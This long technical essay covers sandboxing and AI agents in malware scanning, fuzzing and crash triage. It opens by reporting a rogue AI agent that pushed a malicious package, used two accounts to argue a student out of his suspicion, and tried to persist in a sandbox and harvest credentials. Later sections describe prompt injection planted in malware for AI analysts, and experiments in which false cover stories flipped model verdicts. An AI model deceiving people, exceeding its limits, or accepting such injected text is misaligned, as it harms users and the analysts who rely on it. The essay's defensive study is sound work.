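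Reuters (2026) identified the person who publicly challenged the agent as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had warned the project that a proposed change contained malware, and two accounts run by the agent insisted that it was harmless. Demir told Reuters that their arguments caused some self-doubt. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it and concluded that it did contain malware. The project's developer rejected the change.

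The isolated environment was a Docker container, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, which cites AISI's technical account. The malware worked inside it, and the agent "briefly had access to their sandbox", in AISI's words (quoted in Willison 2026). Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the agent had root privileges (full administrative control) in the container. The agent explored the container, tried to set itself up to survive a restart and watched for GitHub credentials. It recovered none, and AISI found no sign that it had left the container.

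Demir's boundary was not especially strong, because an attacker with root privileges inside a container is well placed to try an exploit against the host's kernel. The security company's sandbox may have been at least as strong. The outcomes differed because Demir's container held no credentials for the agent to find, while the company's scanner leaked some. Demir also ran the code because it looked malicious, whereas the scanner, if Anthropic's July account is right, treated the package as safe.

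Luck may have helped too. The agent could control the container from outside, so the container must have allowed some outbound traffic, which the agent could have used to attack other machines. The result would also have been different if Demir had used an everyday development container, which may hold a GitHub login so that the programmer can upload changes. AISI acknowledged that in several parts of the incident the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

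In a separate run from the same series of tests, an agent placed malicious Python package files in projects that GitHub's Dependabot checks. Gooding reports that the setup script ran in at least 53 Dependabot containers, and that AISI found no escape and no compromise of GitHub's underlying systems. Dependabot's designers had expected this kind of code, so its isolation did not rely on anyone suspecting the files. Chaos Labs explains that Dependabot's update jobs routinely run untrusted package code in isolated containers.

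### One disposable worker for each sample

The agent's attempt to survive in Demir's container shows why an operator should run every sample in a new worker (a container or virtual machine created for one job) and delete the worker afterwards. If a scanner checks many packages on the same machine, the first hostile one can stay there and read later ones. It might also alter the scanning software so that later malware appears clean. This would be worse for the scanner's customers, who would receive false results from a machine that seemed to be working normally.

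A disposable worker limits these effects to one sample, but it cannot undo a theft that has already happened. In the Anthropic case, the agent began collecting credentials almost as soon as real machines installed its package, according to Anthropic's published timeline. The operator therefore needs both disposable workers and the rule on credentials.

Starting a new worker takes time, but losing the shared caches often adds a longer delay. A Python package may depend on dozens of others, and a long-running scanner can keep copies of the common ones. A new worker has to download and install them all again. Package installation also opens and closes many files, which Anthropic found to be much slower under a user-space kernel such as gVisor.

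Letting all the workers write to one cache would restore the speed but break the isolation between samples. A hostile package could replace a common dependency, and later workers would install the replacement. A read-only cache avoids this if a separate, trusted machine fills it, but the operator then has to maintain that machine and decide how often to refresh the copies. If the cache is a day old, it will not contain a malicious dependency published an hour ago, and the scan may miss the attack.

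Restoring a reused worker from a snapshot before each sample is a reasonable compromise if the sample can't access the snapshot. The operator can install common dependencies before taking the snapshot, and every sample then starts from the same clean copy. Like the read-only cache, the snapshot gradually goes out of date.

### Scanners that only read the file

A hostile file can compromise a scanner that only parses it, just as it can compromise a debugger. Two cases from before the AI incidents show how much the parser's privileges matter.

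In May 2017 Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero security team reported a flaw in Microsoft's malware engine, which scanned files for Windows Defender and several other Microsoft products. The engine used its own interpreter for JavaScript-like code to decide whether scripts were dangerous. A specially made file could exploit a bug in the interpreter to run an attacker's code.

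The engine ran without a sandbox under Windows' LocalSystem account, which has nearly complete control of the computer. It also scanned new files automatically, so an attacker could email a malicious file and the scan could trigger the flaw before the recipient opened anything. Leaving suspicious attachments closed would not have helped. Microsoft released a fix within days. In April 2018 it fixed another serious flaw in the same engine, in the code that unpacked RAR archives.

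In October 2018, Microsoft announced that Windows Defender could run in a sandbox. It moved the code that inspects files into a process with few privileges and left tasks such as removing malware to a separate, more privileged process. An attacker who exploited a parser would control only the restricted process and would need a second flaw to take over the computer. Microsoft said it had not seen real attacks aimed at the antivirus software, so the change was a response to attacks that researchers had shown were possible.

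The split was hard to build. Too many requests between the two processes would have slowed every scan, so Microsoft's engineers tried to keep them to a minimum. Both processes also needed the large body of data the engine uses to recognize malware, so the engineers put it in shared read-only memory to avoid keeping two copies. Microsoft at first left the sandbox off for most users while it tested the feature, but users of recent versions of Windows 10 could turn it on. The privileged process still has to act on requests from the restricted one, so an attacker inside the sandbox could look for mistakes in how it handles them.

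The second case involved ExifTool, a program that reads metadata, such as the date and camera model stored in a photograph. In April 2022 the security company CySource reported that its researchers had uploaded a file to VirusTotal and gained control of machines that scanned it. The file exploited a known flaw in ExifTool. CySource described this as a way to run code within VirusTotal's platform and said it had reached more than 50 internal machines.

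Bernardo Quintero, VirusTotal's founder, replied that the machines all belonged to other security companies, which receive files from VirusTotal and analyze them on their own systems. On his account, the researchers did run code on real scanners but were wrong about who owned them.

ExifTool's developer had released a fix in April 2021, so any machine that ran the researchers' code had an older version. Even if VirusTotal updated every computer it owned, that would not protect a partner that had not installed the fix. As with the PyPI package, one upload reached machines at companies the sender had not selected, and each company's safety depended on its own setup.

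Both cases support treating a parser as code exposed to attack, even when it belongs to the security product. Archive unpackers, metadata readers and decompilers should run inside the disposable worker, with few privileges and no credentials. The operator must keep them up to date by rebuilding the worker's image frequently, and must check that new versions have not changed the scan results.

The rule also means that an AI agent outside the sandbox should not copy a sample to its own machine, even if a better tool is installed there. Someone has to add that tool to the worker image instead, and until they do, the agent has to finish the analysis without it.

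## Fuzzing services and the agents that now triage their crashes

A fuzzing service runs the same program millions of times on changing inputs, whereas a package scanner may run each sample only once. Google's OSS-Fuzz has offered this service to open-source projects since 2016. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 projects participate and that the service has helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz runs on ClusterFuzz, an open-source system that distributes fuzzing jobs across machines. By 2023, Google was running the OSS-Fuzz installation of ClusterFuzz on 100,000 virtual machines.

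The participating projects supply the code and the build scripts, so Google runs programs written by more than a thousand outside groups. Most of these groups are reputable, but an attacker who took over one maintainer's account could submit a hostile build. Such an attacker would also have reason to target the service's database of unfixed flaws in widely used software.

### From source code to bug report

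A project's developers write the harnesses, which OSS-Fuzz calls fuzz targets. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) explains that the service creates a container image for the project, compiles the harnesses in it and checks that they work before fuzzing begins. It compiles each harness with a sanitizer, which adds checks that detect memory errors as the program runs. Arya and Chang say in *ClusterFuzz* (2019), their slides on the system they built at Google, that these checks slow the program roughly twofold.

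The build machine uploads the finished programs to cloud storage, and other machines, called bots, download and run them. According to Google's *Fuzzer environment on ClusterFuzz*, the bots receive only the files in one output folder. Packages installed during the build are missing on the bots, so Google advises developers to compile any libraries the harness needs into it. The harness can write only to a temporary directory and cannot use `/dev`, the directory through which Linux programs access hardware devices.

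This division allows package installation, which a strict sandbox would forbid. The build needs package tools and a network connection, but the fuzzing afterward usually needs neither. Another reason builds have to be free of secrets is that anyone studying the service can read the build logs on a dashboard described in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025).

When a harness crashes, ClusterFuzz compares the crash with earlier ones. Arya and Chang's method compares the crash type and the top three informative functions on the call stack, then uses a slower second comparison to group near matches. ClusterFuzz then shrinks the input and runs it against older builds to find the range of changes in which the crash first appeared. It normally files a report only if the crash is reproducible. Once a day it tests whether the developers have fixed the bug. According to Google's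 *Architecture* page for OSS-Fuzz, the report becomes public when ClusterFuzz verifies the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

One crashing input therefore runs many times, on several builds and perhaps over several months. If it can also attack the sandbox, each run is another chance for the attack to succeed.

Arya and Chang advised against deep automatic analysis of a bug's impact because it would not scale. They recommended assuming that every memory corruption was exploitable and ranking bugs roughly by the type and location of the crash. Agents can now do some of the analysis that this system left to developers, but they need more access than a bot that only records crashes.

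Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues* describes how a developer can investigate a crash by downloading the crashing input, rebuilding the project in the same Docker image and running the harness, with a debugger if necessary. Trail of Bits' *OSS-Fuzz*, a guide for coding agents, includes output that shows Google's helper script starting a privileged Docker container. A privileged container has broad control over the host's kernel and devices, so it offers little protection against hostile code.

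This may be acceptable for maintainers testing their own project on their own laptop. An agent that triages crashes from hundreds of projects should run the helper inside a disposable virtual machine, so that an attacker who takes over the kernel controls only a guest that the operator is about to delete.

### Keeping the bug database away from the fuzzers

According to Google's *Architecture* page, ClusterFuzz runs its bots on two kinds of machine. Cheap machines, which the cloud provider may shut down at any time, only fuzz, while regular machines can also shrink inputs and check fixes. This division is for reliability and does not by itself protect the database, because both kinds run code from the projects.

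The sample configuration for a regular Linux bot in Google's *Setting up bots* includes an external network address and a service account, which is a cloud identity for a machine. The account's access scope covers Google Cloud services in general, but what it can do depends on the roles an administrator gives it. Google's *Setting up a production project* says that bots hosted elsewhere also need a service account, to reach the database and cloud storage. If a harness on such a machine can request the account's temporary keys, it may be able to read the bug database without escaping from anything, because the path would be open, as with the package scanner.

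The *Security Sheriff ClusterFuzz instructions* for Google's Chromium browser told staff to upload only obviously harmless test cases, because ClusterFuzz did not support untrusted workloads. The later version, *Security Shepherd ClusterFuzz instructions*, says that ClusterFuzz supports untrusted inputs on Linux only.

ClusterFuzz's developers have worked for years on separating the two kinds of machine. The package list for Google's *ClusterFuzz* (2020) already includes an "untrusted worker process". A code change that IvanBM18 (2026) proposed in *Bulter.py* describes a more recent arrangement, in which tasks run in three steps.

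In the first step, a machine with access to the database collects the job's settings, packs them into a file and uploads it. It then obtains a signed URL, a web address that gives temporary permission to download the file. The second step, the fuzzing itself, can run on a remote machine that receives the URL. In the code, the first machine is a "tworker" and the second a "uworker", presumably for trusted and untrusted worker. The discussion does not describe the third step, but something has to check and save the results.

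If the remote machine has no other cloud permissions, a harness that takes it over gets the files for one job and cannot query the bug database. The machine that saves the results is still exposed because it must read a file that hostile code may have written. It should accept only a simple, fixed format and leave complicated parsing to another untrusted worker.

Installing ClusterFuzz does not guarantee this separation, because IvanBM18 notes that all three steps may run on one machine, depending on the setup. The remote queues also sometimes took hours to acknowledge a task during debugging. The proposed change lets developers run the first step on their own computers instead. That step does not run the fuzzed program, but the developer's computer needs permission to read the project's secrets.

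Google's documentation doesn't fully explain how OSS-Fuzz isolates the programs it runs. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) notes that the production service has features missing from the open-source version. An older copy of Google's run-time rules, *fuzzer environment*, mentions "some security restrictions", but neither that copy nor the newer version names the technology that enforces them. An issue in Google's code repository lists gVisor, a user-space kernel, as a hidden dependency of the system that searches older builds. This suggests that Google ran at least that part of the work under gVisor.

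### When the crash takes down the kernel

syzkaller is a fuzzer for operating-system kernels. Its inputs are short programs that make unusual sequences of system calls, and a successful one crashes the whole operating system.

In syzkaller's documented design, a program called the manager runs on a stable host, where it starts virtual machines, sends them test programs and restarts them after a crash. The manager also stores the crash logs and the corpus, which is the collection of inputs worth reusing. Older descriptions include a second program, syz-fuzzer, inside each virtual machine. In *Trying to understand Syzkaller*, a question to the project's mailing list, Sai (2025) points out that the current source code and diagram no longer mention it.

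A crashing guest cannot erase records kept on the host. But it can still send misleading or malformed results, and the manager has to read them even though the test may have corrupted the kernel that sent them. The manager's message parser is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the hypervisor.

A guide to running syzkaller on ARM processors recommends virtual machines so that any damage from the test programs is "*hopefully* contained". The programs can then run as root without deleting the developer's files or sending out their SSH keys. As in a malware farm, the operator should assume that hostile code fully controls the virtual machine.

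Reproducing a kernel crash takes much more work than rerunning a harness. By default, syzkaller assigns four virtual machines to the job, which can take from a few minutes to an hour. One crash may therefore use up to four machine-hours, and fuzzing may stop while every machine is busy reproducing crashes.

Developers can also reproduce crashes found by syzbot, the service that runs syzkaller continuously. syzkaller's *Reproduce a bug with syzbot's downloadable assets* supplies a disk image, the kernel and debugging symbols. The sample command starts the QEMU emulator in a mode that discards disk changes when the machine stops. It also connects the guest to QEMU's user-mode network, which normally allows outbound traffic through the host. An agent's operator should restrict that traffic, because few kernel crashes need internet access to reproduce.

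Some of these downloads include a file-system image that the test program mounts. An investigator should mount it only in the guest, because mounting it on the host to inspect it would pass the malformed data to the host's kernel, which may have the same bug.

The sample command uses the processor's hardware support for virtualization. If the agent already runs in a virtual machine, that machine needs nested virtualization, the ability to run another virtual machine inside it at nearly full speed. Many sandboxes do not offer nested virtualization. Supporting it also gives the guest more code to attack, because the outer hypervisor has to emulate the processor's virtualization features.

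Software emulation avoids the requirement but is much slower. syzkaller can instead create separate machines on Google's cloud, but its manager then needs cloud credentials. For a triage agent, a small outside service that can only start, stop and reset a few prepared machines would be safer than giving the agent those credentials.

### What a reset after every input would cost

A package scanner can start a new worker for every sample, but fuzzing depends on speed. *Does Programming Language Matter?* reports that more than 99% of OSS-Fuzz projects use libFuzzer, alone or with other fuzzers. LLVM's *libFuzzer* describes an engine that runs in the same process as the library it tests, so it can call the library repeatedly without starting a new program. Because no boundary separates the two, an input that corrupts the library's memory can also corrupt the fuzzer and its records.

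Suppose a test takes one millisecond and resetting the sandbox takes 100 milliseconds. Without resets, one worker can run 1,000 inputs a second. If it resets the sandbox after every input, it runs fewer than ten a second, so the operator needs about 100 times as many workers.

Resetting for every input would be impossible at the scale of OSS-Fuzz. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service processed 10 trillion inputs a day when it had only 47 projects. If each input had required a 100-millisecond reset, resets alone would have kept more than 11 million workers busy all day.

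Resetting once per batch recovers most of the speed. If a batch has *n* inputs, each taking *t* seconds, and a reset takes *s* seconds, the worker runs *n* / (*s* + *nt*) inputs a second. But an input that takes control of the process can affect every later test in the batch. It might hide crashes, produce false ones or keep attacking the sandbox.

The table below uses an invented rate of one input in a million taking control in this way. The rate is probably far too high for most programs, but it shows how the two costs change.

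| Inputs per reset | Inputs per second | Share of inputs run after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 990 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 37% |

Raising the batch size from 10,000 inputs to a million makes the worker only 1% faster, while the share of untrustworthy results rises from 0.5% to 37%. An operator should therefore choose the smallest batch that keeps resetting to a few percent of the worker's time. A timer outside the sandbox also has to trigger the reset, because a hostile input could otherwise prevent the batch from ending.

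Large batches make crashes harder to explain, even without an attacker. syzkaller's *reproducing crashes* warns that when several test programs run in parallel, the last one in the log may not have caused the crash, because an earlier program may have damaged the kernel without immediate symptoms. Triage then has to replay a longer sequence, which is one reason to confirm a crash on a fresh machine.

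Batch resets help when a benign program occasionally receives a dangerous input, but they do little against a hostile project, whose harness can attack from the first input. A service should always use a clean worker when it switches projects.

Resets also leave the corpus in place. ClusterFuzz saves inputs that reach new code, and Arya and Chang describe sharing them between fuzzers. If one of these inputs can take over a worker, the next clean worker may download it and be taken over the same way. Each worker therefore has to treat the corpus as hostile, even though it comes from the service's own storage.

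AFL, which ClusterFuzz supports, can start a program once and then copy the waiting process for each input. Each copy begins with clean memory, so ordinary memory corruption does not carry over to the next test. But all the copies share a kernel, so starting a new copy would not undo an attack on it.

### What a debugger needs from the sandbox

Crash triage involves far fewer runs than fuzzing, so an agent can usually use a new virtual machine for each crash. The agent needs more privileges inside that machine, because a debugger does several things that a sandbox would normally prevent.

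On Linux, a debugger uses the `ptrace` system call to stop another process and to read or change its memory. LeakSanitizer, which looks for memory that a program never releases, uses the same call, so a sandbox that blocks `ptrace` will break some fuzzing jobs as well as the debugger. Developers sometimes respond by making the container privileged, which grants far more access than debugging requires.

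A narrower solution is to have the debugger start the program, since Linux usually allows a process to trace its own children. If the debugger has to attach to a program already running, the operator can grant only the tracing privilege. The agent's software should not be in the same container, because a hostile program with permission to trace other processes could read the agent's memory, including any key the agent uses to reach the language model.

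Debuggers also need a repeatable memory layout. Linux normally places a program's code and data at different addresses on each run, which makes attacks harder but also makes crashes harder to compare. GDB tries to turn this off for the program it is debugging, but Docker's default settings block the request, so the debugger still works but the addresses keep changing. An operator can allow the request in a disposable worker and leave the protection on everywhere else.

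Memory dumps are harder to confine in a container. When a program crashes, Linux can save its memory in a file called a core dump. A single kernel setting, shared with the host, determines where the dump goes. On many systems it sends the dump to a handler program on the host, so a crash inside a container can make privileged software outside it process hostile data. The dump may also contain passwords or keys that were in the program's memory.

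A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the operator can turn off address randomization, save dumps and let the agent debug any process inside it without changing the host. Virtual machines, recommended earlier for kernel crashes, therefore make sense for many ordinary crashes too.

Debuggers and crash handlers have had flaws of their own, as these three cases show.

| Disclosed | Tool | Class of flaw | Fix |
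|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | GDB | Loading a command file from the current directory, even if another user had put it there | Patches at the time; GDB 7.5 later limited automatic loading to trusted directories |
| 2015 | Apport, Ubuntu's crash reporter | Running a file from the crashed program's container with administrator rights on the host | Apport 2.17.1 |
| 2025 | Apport and systemd-coredump | Timing errors that could let a local user read a privileged program's memory dump | Updates from Linux distributions |

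The security company Qualys, which reported the 2025 flaws, also suggested turning off dumps from privileged programs until administrators could install the updates. The 2015 Apport flaw is the most relevant to triage services. The container gave little protection in that case, because a helper on the host trusted a file inside it.

### Where the vulnerability-finding agents run

The developers of these agents describe bug-finding in much more detail than isolation, but they do at least say who confirms a crash.

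Google's **Big Sleep** grew out of Project Naptime, which its Project Zero team described in June 2024. The Naptime agent could browse source code, run Python scripts in a sandbox and use a debugger on the target program. The 2024 description did not specify the kind of sandbox or its network access. The agent reported success through a tool, and a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. In 2025 Google said that the Big Sleep agent found and reproduced each bug without human help, and that an expert reviewed the report before Google sent it out.

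The **AI Cyber Challenge**, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, required teams to build systems that found and fixed bugs without human help. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes one entry, FuzzingBrain. A central service copies the project's source code into an isolated workspace, builds a Docker container for it and compiles the harnesses with each sanitizer. One small project, the Dropbear SSH server, had 17 harnesses, so compiling each with three sanitizers produced more than 50 programs to run.

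FuzzingBrain sends each worker only the name of a harness and its sanitizer, and the worker rebuilds the program and its Docker image locally. This reduces traffic between the machines, but every worker has to run the project's build scripts and may need to download packages. OSS-Fuzz can limit both to its build machines. FuzzingBrain submitted its crashing inputs to the competition, whose own system reran them to confirm the crashes.

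A successor, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), builds and fuzzes C and C++ projects with OSS-Fuzz's tools, which give its agents ready-made harnesses and a sanitizer report on each crash. The tools do not provide the separation between machines that Google may use when it runs the production service on its own infrastructure.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now hosts a framework for combining such systems. The framework, described in OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS Architecture*, uses Docker Compose to run each bug-finding system in its own container on one computer. Support for Microsoft's Azure cloud is planned. The containers keep the systems from interfering with one another but share a kernel, and Docker Compose allows outbound internet traffic by default. Anyone using the framework on untrusted projects should run the whole group in a virtual machine and restrict its network access.

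**OpenAI** announced its agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and released a successor, Codex Security, in 2026. Aardvark tried to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated sandbox before reporting it. The announcement did not describe the sandbox's network or the type of isolation. Because Aardvark checked its own findings, a customer would still want to reproduce them independently.

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had tested Claude Mythos Preview on open-source software. The company ran each project and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Code software, could run the project, add debugging code and use a debugger. It then wrote a report with steps to reproduce the bug. A second agent checked whether the bug was real and important, and human specialists validated reports before Anthropic sent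 them to maintainers.

The agent in this design still has to reach the language model, so an operator copying the design would need a relay that passes only requests to the model. The container also exposes the host's kernel to the project's code and to any test programs the agent writes, unless it runs inside a virtual machine.

An agent that can change the program under test can cause a crash by mistake, for example by adding faulty debugging code or removing a check that protects the real program. The crash should therefore be confirmed on a fresh machine with an unmodified build, and the agent should supply only the crashing input or test program. The Windows kernel benchmark described earlier follows much the same procedure. Confirming one crash this way takes little extra machine time compared with the hours a maintainer could lose to a false report.

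## Malware that carries text meant for the AI analyst

A malware verdict is harder to check than a crash report, which anyone can test by rerunning the input on a clean machine. An analyst has to weigh many small pieces of evidence, some of them written by the malware's author. Isolation can't solve this problem, because the evidence has to leave the sandbox before anyone can use it. The model reads file names, log entries, debugger output and the readable text in a sample, and any of these may contain a prompt injection.

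### How the text reaches the agent

An agent might run on an analyst's workstation and list the readable text in a malware sample held in a virtual machine. The agent's software then adds that text to the model's input along with the analyst's request. If the model follows an instruction in the text and the agent can run commands on the workstation, the agent could read the analyst's private files or use the analyst's logins.

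An agent inside the virtual machine reads the same text, but an attacker usually gains less by misleading it. The agent can run commands in the sandbox, but the sample could do that itself once detonated. The attacker gains more if the agent has something the sample lacks, such as the key for the language model or a connection to the company's case records. The text could also persuade the agent to run a file it meant only to inspect.

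In either place, the text may change the agent's conclusion without causing a single suspicious command.

### Attempts in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program containing a short passage addressed to AI models, an early attempt to replace a model's task and get it to report the file as clean. Somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded the program to VirusTotal in June 2025, and text inside it suggested that its author had named it Skynet. The program looked for signs of a virtual machine, read files that included a private login key, and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. It seemed unfinished, since it only printed the stolen data instead of sending it anywhere.

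The passage did not work when Check Point Research tested it. The researchers made sure the model had no access that could do harm, then had OpenAI's o3 examine the code. o3 carried on with its analysis, and GPT-4.1 did much the same. This was a small test of a clumsy passage, and the researchers expected better attempts to follow, just as malware had become better at detecting sandboxes.

By mid-2026 the technique had appeared in more capable malware. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that SentinelLABS links with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages, in a format like one that analysis software might use to pass data to a model. The messages report expired logins, full disks and repeated failures, apparently to make an agent give up. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether they work.

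If the service treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result, an attacker can get malware past it just by making the agent give up. The service should record the analysis as unfinished and send the file to a person.

### A cover story instead of a command

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested text that falsely describes the malware as a legitimate product and offers innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The text gives the model no orders. The researchers put it in a part of the file that never runs, so the malware should behave as before. They inferred this from how they edited the files and did not confirm it by running them.

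The analyzer extracted each file's metadata, readable text and list of imported system functions, and passed these to a model without any record of the program running. The model returned a verdict (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign), a confidence score and a short explanation.

The team took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection, and measured the attack on the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated malicious in their original form. The team also tested 40 malicious Linux programs.

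| Model | Windows files moved to benign | Windows files rated below malicious | Linux files moved to benign | Linux files rated below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

When the researchers gave Gemini direct commands through the same channel, none of the 35 verdicts changed to benign. A plausible story may therefore change a model's verdict even when direct commands don't. The story fit the Windows malware better than the Linux samples, many of which looked like botnet software for small devices, and this probably explains much of the difference in results between the two sets.

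The Windows figures for GPT and Claude probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues counted downgrades from Gemini's verdicts on the original files, not from each model's own, so a file that GPT had already rated suspicious still counted as a downgrade. The paper's confidence data include nine files that GPT rated suspicious both before and after the change. Still, a real downgrade can help an attacker, because analysts may look at suspicious files later than malicious ones.

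As a defense, the researchers then warned the model in its instructions that the attacker controlled the file's text and metadata, and told it to verify any claims the file contained about itself. In a new comparison, the warning reduced the number of malicious files rated benign from 29 to 15 of 35. All the test files were malicious, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate programs the warning would cause the model to flag.

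Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check such claims before the model sees them. For example, a program can verify a file's digital signature and report whether it matches the company named in the text. This should expose a false claim that the file is a well-known signed product. It would help less when the text names a small developer, because many small developers do not sign their programs.

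### What REMnux keeps and what it sends

The malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, for example, has a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to tools. The agent chooses a tool, and the connector runs it on the REMnux machine (a disposable virtual machine or container) and returns the output to the agent. Analysts can arrange these parts in three ways.

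| Agent runs on | Connector runs on | Does REMnux need internet access? | What the connector lets a misled agent reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Workstation | No | REMnux and, by default, the analyst's files |
| Workstation | REMnux | No | REMnux |
| REMnux | REMnux | Yes, unless the model is local | REMnux |

The table covers only the connector. An agent on the workstation may have other tools there, and these need their own limits.

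When the connector runs on the workstation, its file-transfer tools can read any file and write to any folder that the analyst's account can. REMnux warns that a misled agent could use these tools to copy the analyst's login keys into the analysis machine. A setting that confines transfers to one folder is off by default. Analysts should turn it on, because agents rarely need files from all over the workstation for normal work.

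The connector can also fail. Before version 0.1.73, a specially made file name could run commands on a Windows workstation when the connector copied the file out of a container. The attack did not depend on misleading the model. The maintainers fixed this by no longer building command lines from file names. They now describe the connector as part of the trusted computing base, because it runs outside the container and handles file names from inside it.

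The REMnux connector blocks few of the agent's commands beyond those that would wipe the whole machine, because the maintainers rely on the virtual machine or container as the boundary. It tells the agent to treat all tool output as untrusted, but it doesn't remove suspicious text, since an analyst needs to see exactly what the attacker wrote. SentinelLABS advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. Developers could meet both needs by saving the full output on the analysis machine for a person and giving the model only selected parts.

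Lenny Zeltser, who created REMnux, explains in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* that when an outside company runs the model, the sample stays on the analysis machine but extracted text, network addresses and summaries go to that company. Some malware contains information about its victims, so this can leak that information even if nobody misleads the agent. REMnux advises analysts not to use free or default models for real cases, because the provider might train on the data. A local model avoids this problem but may be less capable.

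### Limiting what a misled agent can do

One common defense is to accept only **fixed-format results** from whatever reads the hostile file. The software that plans the work might receive a number, a date or one choice from a short list, but never free text. A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a four-way verdict at most two, which is too few to hold an instruction to copy a file.

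Giving the planner only predefined fields suits parts of crash triage. The planner may need only the type of crash, the address where it happened and whether it happened again on a clean machine. A stranger may have written the function names, so the software can give the planner a number for each function and save the names for the human report. In malware analysis, the most useful finding may not fit any of these fields. A free-text field for "other observations" would capture it, but would also let a prompt injection through.

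*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a related option in FIDES, a system that tracks where an agent's data came from. The option can let yes-or-no answers and choices from a short list pass a security check because each has limited influence, although FIDES's developers left it off in their own tests. Limited influence is still enough to falsify a malware verdict, because Choi and colleagues' models already had to pick one of four verdicts and the attacker needed only to change which one they picked.

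Another defense is a **reader model with no tools**, which reads the hostile text and reports to a separate model that runs the commands and never sees that text. This protects the workstation well if the reader's answers reach the other model in a fixed format, but it does not make the reader harder to fool. In the *ALIBI* tests, Gemini only read evidence and gave an opinion, and the cover story still changed 30 verdicts.

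Human approval works best for rare and serious actions, such as opening a network connection or copying a file to the workstation. An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one investigation, and if every command needs approval, a tired analyst may approve them without reading. Reading each one carefully takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Approving a verdict is harder than approving an action. A human analyst who reads only the agent's summary sees the evidence after the attacker has influenced how it is interpreted. The analyst also needs the original evidence, especially for files the agent proposes to dismiss. People can also believe a plausible story, and even the student who caught the malicious code in July 2026 felt some self-doubt.

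### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a reader model with strict control over data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees the user's request but not the untrusted data. The planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python that lists every step of the task. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, whenever a step requires reading untrusted text.

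The interpreter also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call. CaMeL calls the records capabilities, using the word more loosely than the operating systems in the next section do.

For example, an analyst might ask for the addresses that a sample contacts to be saved to the case file. The planner would write a program that runs the sample, passes the network log to the reader, extracts the addresses and saves them. Hostile text in the log could make the reader return a false address, but it could not add a step that copies the analyst's login keys, because the planner never sees that text. A policy could also forbid the program from connecting to any address that came from the sample.

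Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings, some with attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with two other defenses, SecureClaw and Progent. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 4 against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent. The comparison comes from SecureClaw's developers, who had an interest in the result.

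In November 2026, Xu, Liu and Nakayama ran CaMeL with 15 openly available models, most of them small (*CapLite*, 2026). When there was no attack, CaMeL completed an average of 24.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.4% for an agent with no defense. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model.

Much of the loss came from the models' programming errors, and the worst model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts. Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and failure rate across all 15 models, although larger models did make fewer such errors within one family. The results are therefore a weak guide to how large the loss would be if CaMeL were used with the strongest current models.

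When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on its security policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. CaMeL also costs more to run than an undefended agent. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text on a typical task with GPT-4o. In Xu and colleagues' tests, where CaMeL often had to repair its programs, it used more than three times as much text in total.

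None of these tests involved malware, which may suit CaMeL less well than office work does. The planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the system therefore needs a description of each tool's output format, and treats providing one as a modest, one-time task. That is reasonable for a debugger or a sandbox log. But an analyst often finds an unfamiliar file inside a sample and has to work out what it is before deciding which tool to use. A plan written in advance can include branches for a few likely cases, but not for everything the analyst might find.

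Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection also has gaps, which could leak secret data. The program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because the interpreter updates its records only for steps that run. The software also retries a task after a policy refuses it, and each refusal can reveal one more bit of a secret. These gaps would matter most to an agent that handles unfixed vulnerabilities.

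### Why a false verdict can survive

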